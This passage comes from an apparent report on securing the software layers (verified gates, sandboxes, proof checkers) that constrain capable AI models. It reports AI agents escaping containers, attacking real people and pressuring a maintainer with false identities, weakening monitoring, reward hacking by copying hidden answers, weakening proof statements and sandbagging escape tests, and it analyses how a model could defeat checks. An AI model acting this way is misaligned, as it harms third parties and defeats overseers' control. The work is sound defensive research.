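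In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems that coordinate data across several computers and found 16 bugs, none in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. An enforcement layer has many such connections, because the gate has to receive requests from one program and pass its decisions to another.

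An AI system found the same pattern in 2026. Ten agents had built lean-zip, a version of a standard compression library, and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes having Claude attack the library after removing the proofs and documentation, so that Claude would not know the code was verified and give up. In more than 105 million test runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. It found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on, and a way to crash lean-zip's archive reader, about which nothing had been proved.

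A specially crafted archive could trigger either flaw. The theorem about compression and decompression offers little protection, because it covers only data that the library compressed itself, and an attacker can send a file that no compressor would produce.

### Flaws in the proof tools

A proof checker is also software. To limit the damage from its bugs, designers usually make a small kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) the final check on every step. A bug elsewhere in the tool may then waste the user's time, but shouldn't get a false theorem accepted.

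For many years this seemed to be enough. In an old discussion with Schmalz and others on the mailing list for Isabelle, the prover used for seL4, Lawrence Paulson wrote that he had never seen such a bug spoil anyone's work, but had often seen work spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. However, those users wanted their theorems to be true. An AI model that aims to leave a hidden weakness in the gate, or is simply rewarded for finishing the proof, has an incentive to look for bugs in the checker.

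AI systems can now help find flaws in a proof checker's kernel. On July 22, 2026, the Lean project fixed a kernel flaw that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). The flaw let a false theorem pass only if malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs that may be dishonest. Six days later, the project fixed another flaw, found by Ramana Kumar, that did affect comparator.

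An independently written checker called nanoda did not have the flaw Kumar exploited, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post by skybrian that quotes Lean's account, Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. Using two checkers protects well against accidents, since an honest mistake is unlikely to pass both, but less well against an author who can study each checker and write a proof that passes both.

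Provers can list the assumptions behind a theorem, and that list sometimes exposes a false proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text function in Lean whose compiled code gave a different answer from its logical definition. That contradiction could be used to "prove" anything. The company found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6. The kernel was not at fault, and the list showed that the proof relied on the compiler. Red Hat (2026) records a flaw in another prover, Rocq, where the list gave no sign that a proof was false.

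Even when a proof is valid, a compiler can silently turn the verified source code into wrong machine code. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that neither the proof nor a code review will catch this error. It also reports that Csmith led to 50 bug fixes in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs.

According to Computer Things, prover bugs are much rarer than any other reason verified code goes wrong, and that still seems right for people who write their own proofs. But when a possibly hostile model writes the proof, the checker becomes part of the attack surface because it processes input the model wrote.

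### A verified gate on an ordinary kernel

Four kinds of risk remain after a successful proof: a wrong specification, a false assumption, unverified components around the proved code, and flaws in the proof tools. Suppose a company has fully verified its gate's decision function and runs it on Linux, on the same machine as the model's code.

| Remaining risk | How it could defeat the verified gate |
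|---|---|
| Wrong specification | The theorem is about the destination of a request, but the builders also needed to restrict the data in it |
| False assumption | The proof treats a file as fixed, but another program changes it after the check |
| Unverified surroundings | The function returns "deny", and the code that passes on its answer reports "allow" |
| Flawed proof tools | The checker accepts a false proof, or the compiler produces wrong code |

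The categories overlap. For example, a Linux flaw that lets the model overwrite the gate's memory is part of the unverified surroundings, and it also violates the assumption that only the gate changes its own memory.

That flaw is probably the biggest danger in this design. If the model's code breaks out of its container through the kernel, as OpenAI's agents did on July 19, it can replace the gate with a program that allows everything. The theorem is still true of the original gate, but that gate is no longer running. Even if the company had verified all of Cedar's 15,693 lines, that would be less than 0.1% of the code involved, using a conservative estimate of 20 million lines for the kernel. Much of the kernel consists of drivers that a given machine never loads, so the verified share of the code that actually runs would be larger, but still small.

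The proof prevents a model from getting around the decision function by finding a request that the function handles wrongly. The gain is modest if the function was already simple and the text reaches it through an unverified parser. For example, a proof would have needed a specification of the shell's language to rule out the parsing errors in Claude Code's read-only check.

Engineers should therefore start by proving the code that receives the model's input, even if other parts are easier to prove. They should also move the gate off the model's kernel. *Airlock* does this with a separate virtual machine, though a complete Linux kernel still runs inside it. A gate needs far less computing power than the agents do, so a company could instead run it on a small separate computer, using one of the seL4 configurations that have integrity and confidentiality proofs. Someone would still have to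 check the network driver, and the sandbox would need its own evidence.

### Whether proof costs too much

The usual objection to formal proof is its cost. Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, concedes in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that even experts find proofs extraordinarily difficult to construct and that the cost "quickly becomes prohibitive". At seL4's rate of about 480 lines of code per person-year, 20 million lines of kernel would take about 42,000 person-years, even if the difficulty did not grow with size.

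AI has made some proofs far cheaper. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, which worked on two widely used encryption libraries without changing the code that runs. The paper reports full functional verification in 11.4 hours, for $466.99 in model usage fees. People had to specify what each public function should do and supply a collection of trusted mathematical facts. For at least one of the encryption libraries, the proof did not cover the faster versions of the code that use special processor instructions.

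Operating system proofs are harder because many parts depend on each other. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* combines a language model with conventional proof tools and proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. However, humans had already chosen and stated those theorems, which is a large part of the work. A kernel proof also needs every theorem it depends on, and the unproved ones are probably harder.

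Users report mixed results with AI agents that write proofs. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* (2026) estimates that agents could cut the time for a proof from the four person-weeks it took in 2025 to less than one, though the company has not repeated the work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code completed many complex steps but needed an expert as its project manager. Fiducia spent about $3,000 over four days on a proof in Rocq, and Claude left five intermediate statements unproved.

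The length of a proof is becoming less of an obstacle. In August 2026, Claude began work on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that came to about 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems, according to Anthropic (2026). Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means, but nobody has a comparable statement of what an agent's enforcement layer should do.

On this evidence, the effort of verification is no longer a good reason to leave a small gate or parser unverified if a capable model might attack it, though it is still a good reason not to expect a verified Linux. A large program that wasn't designed for proof also lacks a specification, and AI can't make the proof easier until someone has decided what to prove.

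### Who checks the specification

In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes that a person write the specification and an AI system write both the program and the proof. The person then needs only a small proof checker, which greatly reduces how much people have to trust, but the guarantee depends on the specification asking for the right thing.

A formal proof shows that software meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that a misplaced trust boundary "will be faithfully proved correct" against a specification that contains the same mistake. If OpenAI had proved that its containers could reach the internet only through trusted services, and had listed the package server as one of them, the theorem would still have been true when the agents escaped.

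Reading a specification is less work than reading the program. Cedar's model, for example, is about a ninth as long as the Rust code. Even though cryptographers can compare a specification with a published standard, *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) still calls for careful human review and testing of each formal version. The builders of a gate usually have to write their own standard.

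*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes how AI agents built verified programs for checking the output of other reasoning tools, and how people and independent reviewers examined every specification. The reviews found real defects, some in the published standards. One false proof got through because two trusted components parsed the same text differently, much as a gate and a shell can parse a command differently. No human had read the trusted parsers. Having two checkers for each format exposed errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but it gives less protection against a misunderstanding built into both.

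A model may also replace the statement it was asked to prove with an easier one. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) describes models that do this without showing that the two statements are equivalent. To guard against this kind of cheating, CryptoProver's builders check whether the model has edited protected files, removed something it had to prove or recovered an old proof from the project's history. A proof of an enforcement layer needs checks at least this strict, especially if the model writing the proof is related to the one the layer will constrain.

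An honest reader can easily miss some differences between a theorem and the plain-language requirement it is meant to express. AI Engineer (2026) notes that lean-zip's theorem applied only to data smaller than one gibibyte (about a billion bytes), although the requirement had no such limit. By June, according to a presentation by Lean (2026), a limit chosen by the caller had replaced the fixed one. Such a limit matters little for a compression library, but if a gate's proof covered only requests up to a certain length, an adversary could evade its guarantee by sending a longer one.

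Writing the specification can be useful even before anyone proves anything, because the builders have to state their trust boundaries. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that a large verification effort found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities, but did find documentation that misrepresented what functions did, as well as missing safety annotations.

Reviewers can test a specification by proving simple consequences that everyone expects, as Cedar's team did with its rule about forbidding. They can also break the program on purpose and confirm that the proof then fails. A second model can search for harmful actions that the specification allows, and a person can judge each example without trusting the model that found it.

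When a proof fails shortly before a release, the team will be tempted to weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. *After Cheap Discovery* therefore recommends reviewing any change to a specification as a security-relevant event. The constrained model should not have permission to edit the specification or the list of assumptions, because a one-line change to either could let an insecure gate pass with a valid proof.

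## What certification and penetration testing measure

Most of the software in an enforcement layer has no formal proof and is unlikely to get one soon. Builders rely instead on design reviews, tests, hired attackers, security updates and sometimes a certificate from an independent laboratory. These all find flaws, but they measure how well a system withstood particular people working for a particular amount of time, and a capable model may be a very different attacker.

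### Tiger teams

By the late 1960s, the US government had specialists trying to get past the security controls of shared computers. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that the Rand Corporation, a research institute, did some of these early studies. These groups became known as *tiger teams*, and their work was an early form of *penetration testing*, in which experts attack a system to find its flaws.

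Every tiger team that Anderson's panel knew of had broken into its target system, but the panel still doubted that such teams could show whether a system was secure. A test's result depends heavily on the team's skill and experience, and repairing the flaws the team finds does not show that it found them all. If a team did fail to get in, the panel wrote, the state of the system's security would be "unknown".

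The panel described a large system that a team had broken into. Its user and manufacturer then made and tested more than 250 changes to the operating system, which took 10 to 15 person-years. In a second exercise, attackers broke in again with less than one person-week of work, under 1/500 of the labour spent on the changes. The panel called patching known flaws "futile" for the security the Air Force needed, unless the underlying design was also improved.

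It also estimated, in 1972 dollars, what a malicious user would have to spend to break into a system:

| What the owner does | Cost to the owner | Cost to break in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $3,000 |
| Repairs the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rebuilds selected parts | $1.5 to 2.5 million | $100,000 to 250,000 |
| Redesigns and rebuilds everything | $10 million | "blocked" |

These are rough guesses, and "blocked" now looks optimistic. But labour clearly made up most of the attacker's costs. Three months of an analyst's time accounted for $6,000 of the $8,000 cost of attacking a repaired system, so an attacker with cheap expert labour would have paid far less.

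### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

The *Common Criteria* are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Government bodies in 12 countries, including the United States, Germany and Japan, jointly publish them. A laboratory examines a product against a written list of its security claims, and a certification body confirms the result. The *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), published by the board that maintains the standard (CCMB), sets out the evaluators' work.

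The evaluators examine the design, the instructions for users, the developer's procedures for delivering the product and fixing flaws, and the tests. The *evaluation assurance level*, or EAL, determines how much evidence they need. atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024) places the seven levels among the standard's predefined packages. At EAL 1 the evaluators mainly test the product's functions, while EAL 7 also requires a formally verified design. A higher level requires more evidence for the product's claims, but those claims may be modest.

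The vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) is the part closest to a real attack, and it has five levels of its own. At levels 1 and 2, evaluators need to know the flaws that appear on security mailing lists and in regular bulletins. From level 3, they also search conference papers and academic theses. At levels 4 and 5, they go through all the design evidence, following a plan set in advance. Penetration tests then show which suspected flaws an attacker could use.

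Evaluators who apply this method well will look in many of the right places. CCMB asks them to consider whether an attacker could trick a trusted process into changing a protected file (the confused deputy problem), and what would happen if an attacker stopped the logging program, filled the log or flooded the alarm queue. For evaluating software that constrains an AI system, the weaker part of the method is how it measures the attacker.

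### How evaluators score an attack

*Attack potential* is a score for the effort an attack takes. Evaluators give points for each of five factors and add them up:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 2 for up to two weeks, 10 for up to three months, 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several different fields |
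| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical information |
| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 if the attack needs access for less than a day, 4 for less than a month, 10 for longer |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several bespoke kinds |

Elapsed time covers finding the flaw, writing the exploit and carrying out the attack. (The methodology also has values for periods between those shown.) The easiest successful attack determines how high a level the product can pass:

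| Total points | Attack potential needed | Highest AVA_VAN level the product can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 5 |

A product can therefore earn a certificate despite a known, exploitable flaw, as long as the attack takes more effort than the claimed level covers. Evaluators call such a flaw a *residual vulnerability*. No large product is free of flaws, so the rule is sensible when the effort required keeps attackers away. The rule depends on the effort score staying roughly right for as long as people rely on the certificate.

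CCMB acknowledges that the method's point values are "not mathematically proven" and that evaluators may need to adjust them for a particular technology. It also acknowledges that the factors can substitute for one another, so an attacker with more expertise may need less time.

### One flaw, scored twice

Suppose a company runs a model's code in microVMs. It has modified the open-source program that emulates devices for them, and it shares the new design only with partners who sign a non-disclosure agreement. The modified program has a flaw that would let code in the sandbox take over the host. An attacker has to know the new design to find the flaw. The attacker can use it only after the same sandbox has run for ten days, because the flaw depends on a counter that nobody can speed up.

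A human team that includes an expert in virtual machines needs three months and ordinary computers for the whole attack. The right-hand column shows an illustrative score for the same attack by a capable model, assuming the model needs less than two weeks, including the ten days of waiting.

| Factor | Human team | Model (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 10 | 2 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 |
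| Knowledge of the product | 3 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 23 (High) | 9 (Basic) |

With the human score, the product can pass AVA_VAN level 4 and keep the flaw. With the model's score, it fails at every level.

The zero for expertise is debatable. The methodology was written for human attackers, and one could argue that a person who uses a model gets its expertise with almost no effort. CCMB recognises a similar effect when others create and distribute attack tools that require little skill. But one could also treat the model itself as the attacker and count it as an expert, which would keep the six points. If only a few companies can get the model, an evaluator might also count it as specialised equipment and add four more. Even with both changes, the total is 19, one point short of High, so the product still fails the level it passed before.

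The other three factors stay the same because a better model does not automatically have the company's private documents, more days of access or a special instrument. Much agent software is public and runs on standard equipment, so the factors for private knowledge and equipment are often zero. The window of opportunity is then the main factor the defender can still control. If the company replaced every sandbox daily, the counter would never reach the necessary value, and the attack would fail whether a person or a model tried it.

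### What models could do by 2026

Good evidence supports the assumption that models can easily supply expertise and time. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. On the Common Criteria's scale, an attack that a layman completes within a day scores zero points for both expertise and time.

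The model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and had been there for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg for 16 years, although researchers test that video library with millions of randomly generated files. Long review and heavy testing had evidently not removed all the serious flaws from these programs.

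One flaw that Mythos Preview found directly concerns sandboxes. It is in software that runs virtual machines, and it lets a guest write to the host's memory where it shouldn't, even though the software is written in a language meant to prevent memory errors. The model could not use the flaw to take over the host.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and outsiders could check little of this at first because developers had not yet fixed most of the flaws. In some independent review, expert contractors examined 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. The published examples are mostly memory errors, which the researchers chose partly because software can confirm them reliably. They are weaker evidence of whether the model can find a confused deputy or a forgotten route around a gate.

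An attacker also has to turn a flaw into an exploit, and the improvement was largest at this step. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts on flaws in Firefox. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were most concerned by the model's ability both to build the parts of an attack and to combine them into a complete one. This ability is a problem for evaluators who score flaws one at a time. CCMB warns that several flaws, each considered alone, may suggest high resistance to attack, while their combination is much easier to exploit.

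AISI measures how well models carry out long attacks on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks. One attack has 32 steps, from first exploration to full control of a company's network, and would take a person about 20 hours. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of AISI's results, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

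Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. Long attacks can become practical quite suddenly because small improvements at each step compound. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a 30% chance of completing them all would require a 96.3% chance of success at each step (0.963³² ≈ 0.3). At 90% per step, the model would complete 3% of its attempts, and at 99% it would complete 72%.

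*Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI set this threshold and judged whether the model met it, so the rating is not an independent measurement. Still, anyone who builds an enforcement layer for such a model should take its maker's assessment seriously.

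### Attacks that nobody requested

An attacker with enough skill may still have no reason to attack, so CCMB includes motivation in its discussion of attack potential and notes that attackers are more likely to target valuable assets. This is a reasonable guide to human attackers, but models have attacked targets simply because doing so seemed useful for an assigned task.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in July 2026 in which seven models attacked simulated networks in a total of 122 runs. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions AISI counted, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35.

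In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. No agent broke out of its sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems.

The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. However, agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the simulated networks as the targets and named several systems as out of scope. But AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing the internet.

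Willison finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing classifiers. He is right that the setup gave the models a lot of freedom, and the results don't give a rate for ordinary use. Most of the actions also belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so 9 runs in 43 is a poor estimate even for this test. But the agents chose targets that nobody had given them. A sandbox with nothing valuable behind it may therefore still face a determined attack if breaking it seems to help with a task.

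The agents' activity began on July 25. AISI's general security monitoring detected it three days later, on July 28, and AISI contained it within about an hour.

### A thousand attempts

The basic attack-potential score does not account for luck. CCMB lets evaluators justify a different rating if an attack relies on unlikely events. But a success rate of one in a thousand is a weaker reason to tolerate an attack if the attacker can try a thousand times.

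If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this is about 63% with 1,000 attempts and about 95% with 3,000.

Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, and found the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen others. A person who needed a day for each attempt would take almost three years to make that many. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

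Real attempts on the same sandbox are not independent, because they all face the same software. If it has no flaw that the model can find, the thousandth attempt will fail like the first. An average success rate of 0.001 might mean that one sandbox in a thousand is easy to break and the others are impossible to break. A thousand attempts on a randomly chosen sandbox would then have only a 0.1% chance of breaking it. More generally, when p differs between systems, using its average in the formula overstates the chance of breaking a randomly chosen one. This favours the defender, but a company that runs many identical sandboxes may lose all of them to one flaw.

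Attackers do better when they remember what they have tried. CCMB gives the example of a numerical code with 5,026 possible values and a lock that allows one guess a minute. An attacker who never repeats a guess succeeds after 42 hours on average, and always within 5,026 guesses. An attacker who guesses at random each time has only a 63% chance of succeeding in that many guesses. Even with the lock, the attack scores only one point.

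Several agents can avoid repeating work in the same way. Anthropic told each agent to focus on a different file so that they would not all find the same flaw. In AISI's test, later agents found and reused accounts left by an earlier one, and OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries on a message board. When agents cooperate, the formula can understate their chance of success.

Failed attempts may also set off an alarm, which helps the defender if someone responds. But an attacker with a copy of the software can practise without touching the real system, so the defender can see only the final attempt. Limits on the number of tries therefore help much more against guessing a password, which the attacker has to do on the real system, than against exploiting a flaw in public code.

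Together, these effects can push the true figure well above or below 63%. A sandbox's builder usually cannot tell which, because that depends on whether the sandbox has an undiscovered flaw.

### Patches and the time to install them

Developers usually fix a known flaw with a security update, but publishing the fix also helps attackers locate the flaw. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the public identifier of a flaw and a reference to the code change that fixed it, and the model wrote working exploits without further help. One exploit that combined several flaws took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Such work has historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw.

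The *patch window* is the time between the release of a fix and its installation. Suppose a company installs updates every 30 days and fixes appear at random times. If attackers need d days to write an exploit, the company is exposed to a working exploit for an average of (30 − d)²/60 days per flaw. That is about 4 days if the exploit takes two weeks to write and 14 days if it takes one day, so the company's exposure more than triples even though it installs updates as often as before.

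Carlini and colleagues recommend automatic updates and faster releases, which will help with published flaws but not with flaws that only the attacker knows. At the time of their report, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found. One reason was that people had to check the most serious reports before sending them to developers, and they could not do this as fast as the model found flaws.

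Fast security updates also complicate certification, because a certificate applies only to the version that the laboratory examined. Until someone has assessed an update, the customer may have to choose between the certified version and the repaired one. If a capable model might attack the known flaw, the repaired version is normally the better choice.

### What a clean test shows about a stronger attacker

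A penetration test that finds nothing is evidence about the tester's chance of breaking in. As in tests of a learned gate, n independent failed attempts put this chance below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A stronger attacker's chance is probably at least as high, but the test does not limit how much higher it could be. If a weak tester does break in, that suggests stronger attackers could too.

Such a limit can be valid for one model and too low for its successor. In the Anthropic tests that Carlini and colleagues describe, Opus 4.6 ran once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and never gained full control of a program. If the attempts were independent, its chance of doing so on each run was below about 1 in 2,300. Its successor, Mythos Preview, gained full control of ten fully patched targets, or about 1 in 700 runs, which is more than three times that limit.

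AISI's simulated network had the same problem. Testers who used only Opus 4.6 could have reported that the model never took over the network, although it completed half the steps on average. Counting completed steps gave more warning than recording only success or failure. Similarly, early models failed completely on the hardest tasks in SandboxEscapeBench before a later model succeeded.

Most tests also have a limited budget. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a European standard under which certification schemes set the evaluators' skill levels and estimate the time for each task in advance. This makes certificates cheaper and easier to compare. But a model that can search for longer than the evaluators may find flaws they missed.

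A model used as a tester may also hold back, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done when it gave up on escape tasks early. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that, in tests of the model's behaviour, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI added this sentence six days after releasing the model.

A test that finds no flaws is more useful if the testers report which model they used, how many attempts it made, what information it had and how far it got. Testers can also hide known flaws in a copy of the system and count how many the model finds, although this measures only how well it finds flaws like those. When a stronger model becomes available, they need to repeat the test even if the software has not changed.

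## Does standard assurance suffice against a capable model?

One can make a simple case that it does:

1. The enforcement layer is ordinary software.
2. Ordinary methods, such as careful design, testing, hired attackers and quick updates, can secure ordinary software.
3. The model has no power over the world except through the enforcement layer.
4. Ordinary methods can therefore constrain the model.

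Software is secure only against attackers with limited skill, time and access, so methods that keep out human intruders may not keep out a capable model. The argument for relying on standard assurance leaves out this limit. It is appealing because engineers would not have to solve a new problem. They do not know how to make a language model trustworthy, but they have been securing software for more than fifty years.

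### Two designs that rely on standard practice

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes an agent split into two processes. The language model runs in one, which has no access to files or a command shell and can contact only the model's provider and the other process. The other process, the engine, checks each proposed action, carries out the ones it allows and keeps the log. Fokou treats the model as completely untrusted and the engine as trusted.

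The attacker in Fokou's threat model can take over the AI model's reasoning, plant false memories and aim actions at the checks. Fokou assumes that the attacker cannot run code on the host outside the agent system, alter the engine's program file or compromise the process that delivers it. He leaves those threats to "standard operational security practices", such as signing programs and controlling access to the host. He therefore assumes that ordinary methods are enough to protect the engine, and does not try to show it. He acknowledges that if someone compromised the engine, for instance through a flaw in the Go runtime, "the entire security model fails".

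Fokou tested the checks by sending 280 harmful actions directly to the engine. Three language models had refused to propose harmful actions in earlier trials, so testing through a model would mostly have measured its refusals. In the default configuration, the engine blocked 277 of the 280 harmful actions and none of 50 harmless ones. In the strictest configuration, it blocked all 280 but also 18 of the harmless actions. Fokou had fixed gaps in the rules that early tests exposed before making the final count, so new attacks would probably succeed somewhat more often. The 280 actions were also a fixed list, whereas a model could learn from each blocked action and try something else.

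Fokou acknowledges that the engine checks the command that starts a script but not the script's contents. A model can therefore write a script and ask the engine, which has full access to the host, to run it. Unless something else confines that script, the model has nearly the power that the threat model rules out.

Bhattarai and Vu do claim sufficiency, but only for *authorization security*, meaning that the system never carries out an action or data transfer that the policy forbids. They say this is not enough for overall safety, because a user who is allowed to send email can still send a harmful one.

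Bhattarai and Vu's trusted components are the parser, the policy engine, the data labeller, the tool adapters and the log. They advise builders to keep these small, write them in memory-safe languages, sandbox the adapters, and verify the parser and the policy engine. This is sound, standard advice, but their theorem holds only if the gate is correct, so these measures have to succeed completely. They reject learned defences partly because even a 5% attack success rate is too high when a single success can leak credentials. By the same standard, an undiscovered parser bug is unacceptable even if random tests would rarely trigger it.

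### How the premises hold up

The enforcement layer is mostly ordinary software, apart from any learned classifier and any person who approves actions. Its situation is less ordinary, because the attacker starts inside the constrained environment and runs its own code there by design. Cloud computing is a strong precedent for relying on standard assurance, since cloud companies have run strangers' programs side by side for years and customers rarely break into each other's machines. But those companies could spend heavily on a few widely used components, and the strangers were people rather than AI models.

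Whether ordinary methods can secure the layer depends on how capable the model is compared with the people and tools that test it. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that capabilities have outpaced several of developers' risk management practices, and that risks now emerge earlier, during model development.

Configurations also drift. OpenAI blames human error, seemingly unrelated changes that add up over days or weeks, and engineers who do not realise that a change matters for security. Two months after the company began rebuilding its research environment, the misconfigured name lookup service of September 20 let an agent reach the internet. People have always made such mistakes when applying ordinary methods, even if the methods themselves are sound. Human attackers often failed to notice a gap before somebody closed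 it, but a large group of agents that probes constantly is much less likely to miss one.

The model also often has power outside the layer. It can persuade its user to do by hand what the gate would refuse, a threat that Fokou explicitly excludes. Companies also use agents to write and repair their own software, and two of OpenAI's agents removed or weakened monitoring while doing such work. If the constrained model or a closely related one writes or reviews the engine's code, Fokou can no longer assume that the attacker has no influence on what the company delivers. Finally, someone who steals the model can run it without an enforcement layer. Westover (2026) points out in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that checking a company's own deployments does not address this danger.

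A narrower version of the argument holds. Ordinary methods may be enough as long as the model can act only through the layer, the layer is small, and the testers are at least as capable as the model. The defender has some control over each of these conditions.

### What the defender can choose

The builder of an enforcement layer can decide what the model gets to attack, whereas in most security work the defender has to protect whatever the business already runs. For example, an agent that only summarises documents doesn't need a command shell, so the builder can leave it out.

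In Parallax, the main agent loads groups of tools when it needs them. Fokou counts this as a protection, since nobody can misuse a tool that the agent hasn't loaded, but a hostile model would load the tools it wants. The main agent delegates work to other agents, which get a fixed set of tools at the start and cannot load more. This is a firmer limit, provided a hostile model doesn't pick the set.

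The builder can also delete the environment after each task, which removes files, accounts and half-finished attacks. Deletion works less well in training, because what the agent learned may remain in the model after the environment is gone. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. According to OpenAI, it exploited a flaw in the setup to access the hidden library, copied the answer and received a reward, so training reinforced the behaviour.

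Withholding information slows a model's attempts to get around its constraints. Fokou's engine does not let the agent read the engine's rules, but each refusal reveals a little about them, and the source code is public. Secrecy is a poor main defence against a model that gets many tries, but there is still no reason to give the model the network plan.

The defender's largest advantage may be the ability to search for flaws first, with the same models, the full source code and no need to hide. Suppose the layer contains N flaws. The defender finds and repairs each with probability d, and the attacker independently finds each with probability a. The chance that the attacker finds at least one unrepaired flaw is 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))ᴺ. With a = 0.1, this chance depends on d as follows.

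| Flaws in the layer | Defender does not search | Defender finds 90% of the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 2 | 19% | 2% |

In this example, building a layer with a tenth of the flaws reduces the risk about as much as having the defender search it well, and doing both reduces the risk to 2%. If the two sides use the same model, their searches will not be independent. Here that helps the defender, who has probably already repaired the flaws that the attacker would find most easily. This benefit shrinks when the constrained model is newer than the one that did the search, and it could disappear if the searching model deliberately left a flaw unreported.

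### Layers and shared causes

Even a good search can miss a flaw, so builders usually add a second layer. Suppose each layer has a 1% chance of failing during a training run. If the failures are independent, the chance that both layers fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%.

A *common-cause failure* occurs when one fault or discovery defeats several layers together. If each layer fails with probability p, and a share β of its failures come from causes common to all the layers, the chance that two layers both fail is approximately βp + ((1 − β)p)². With p = 1% and β = 10%, this gives 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%. That is about eleven times the 0.01% chance if the layers failed independently.

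| Number of layers | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |

A third layer hardly helps, because the shared causes alone contribute 0.1%. To get two layers down to 0.02%, the builders would have to reduce the shared part to about 1% of failures. Once a system has two layers, looking for what they have in common is therefore usually better than adding another.

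Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities also makes sense only if the attacker has to get through every layer. If there are two routes out, each guarded by one layer that fails independently 1% of the time, the chance that at least one route is open is almost 2%, compared with 1% for a single route. OpenAI's network controls blocked the agent on July 9, but it went out through the package server instead. The company had several protections at the time, but they were not all on the same path.

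### One attacker for every layer

Builders can remove many shared causes of failure. They can use different code in each layer, run the layers on different machines, and give them separate credentials, administrators and update channels. A flaw or a stolen key in one layer then doesn't automatically open the next. But the same model may attack every layer, so its skill remains a shared cause of failure.

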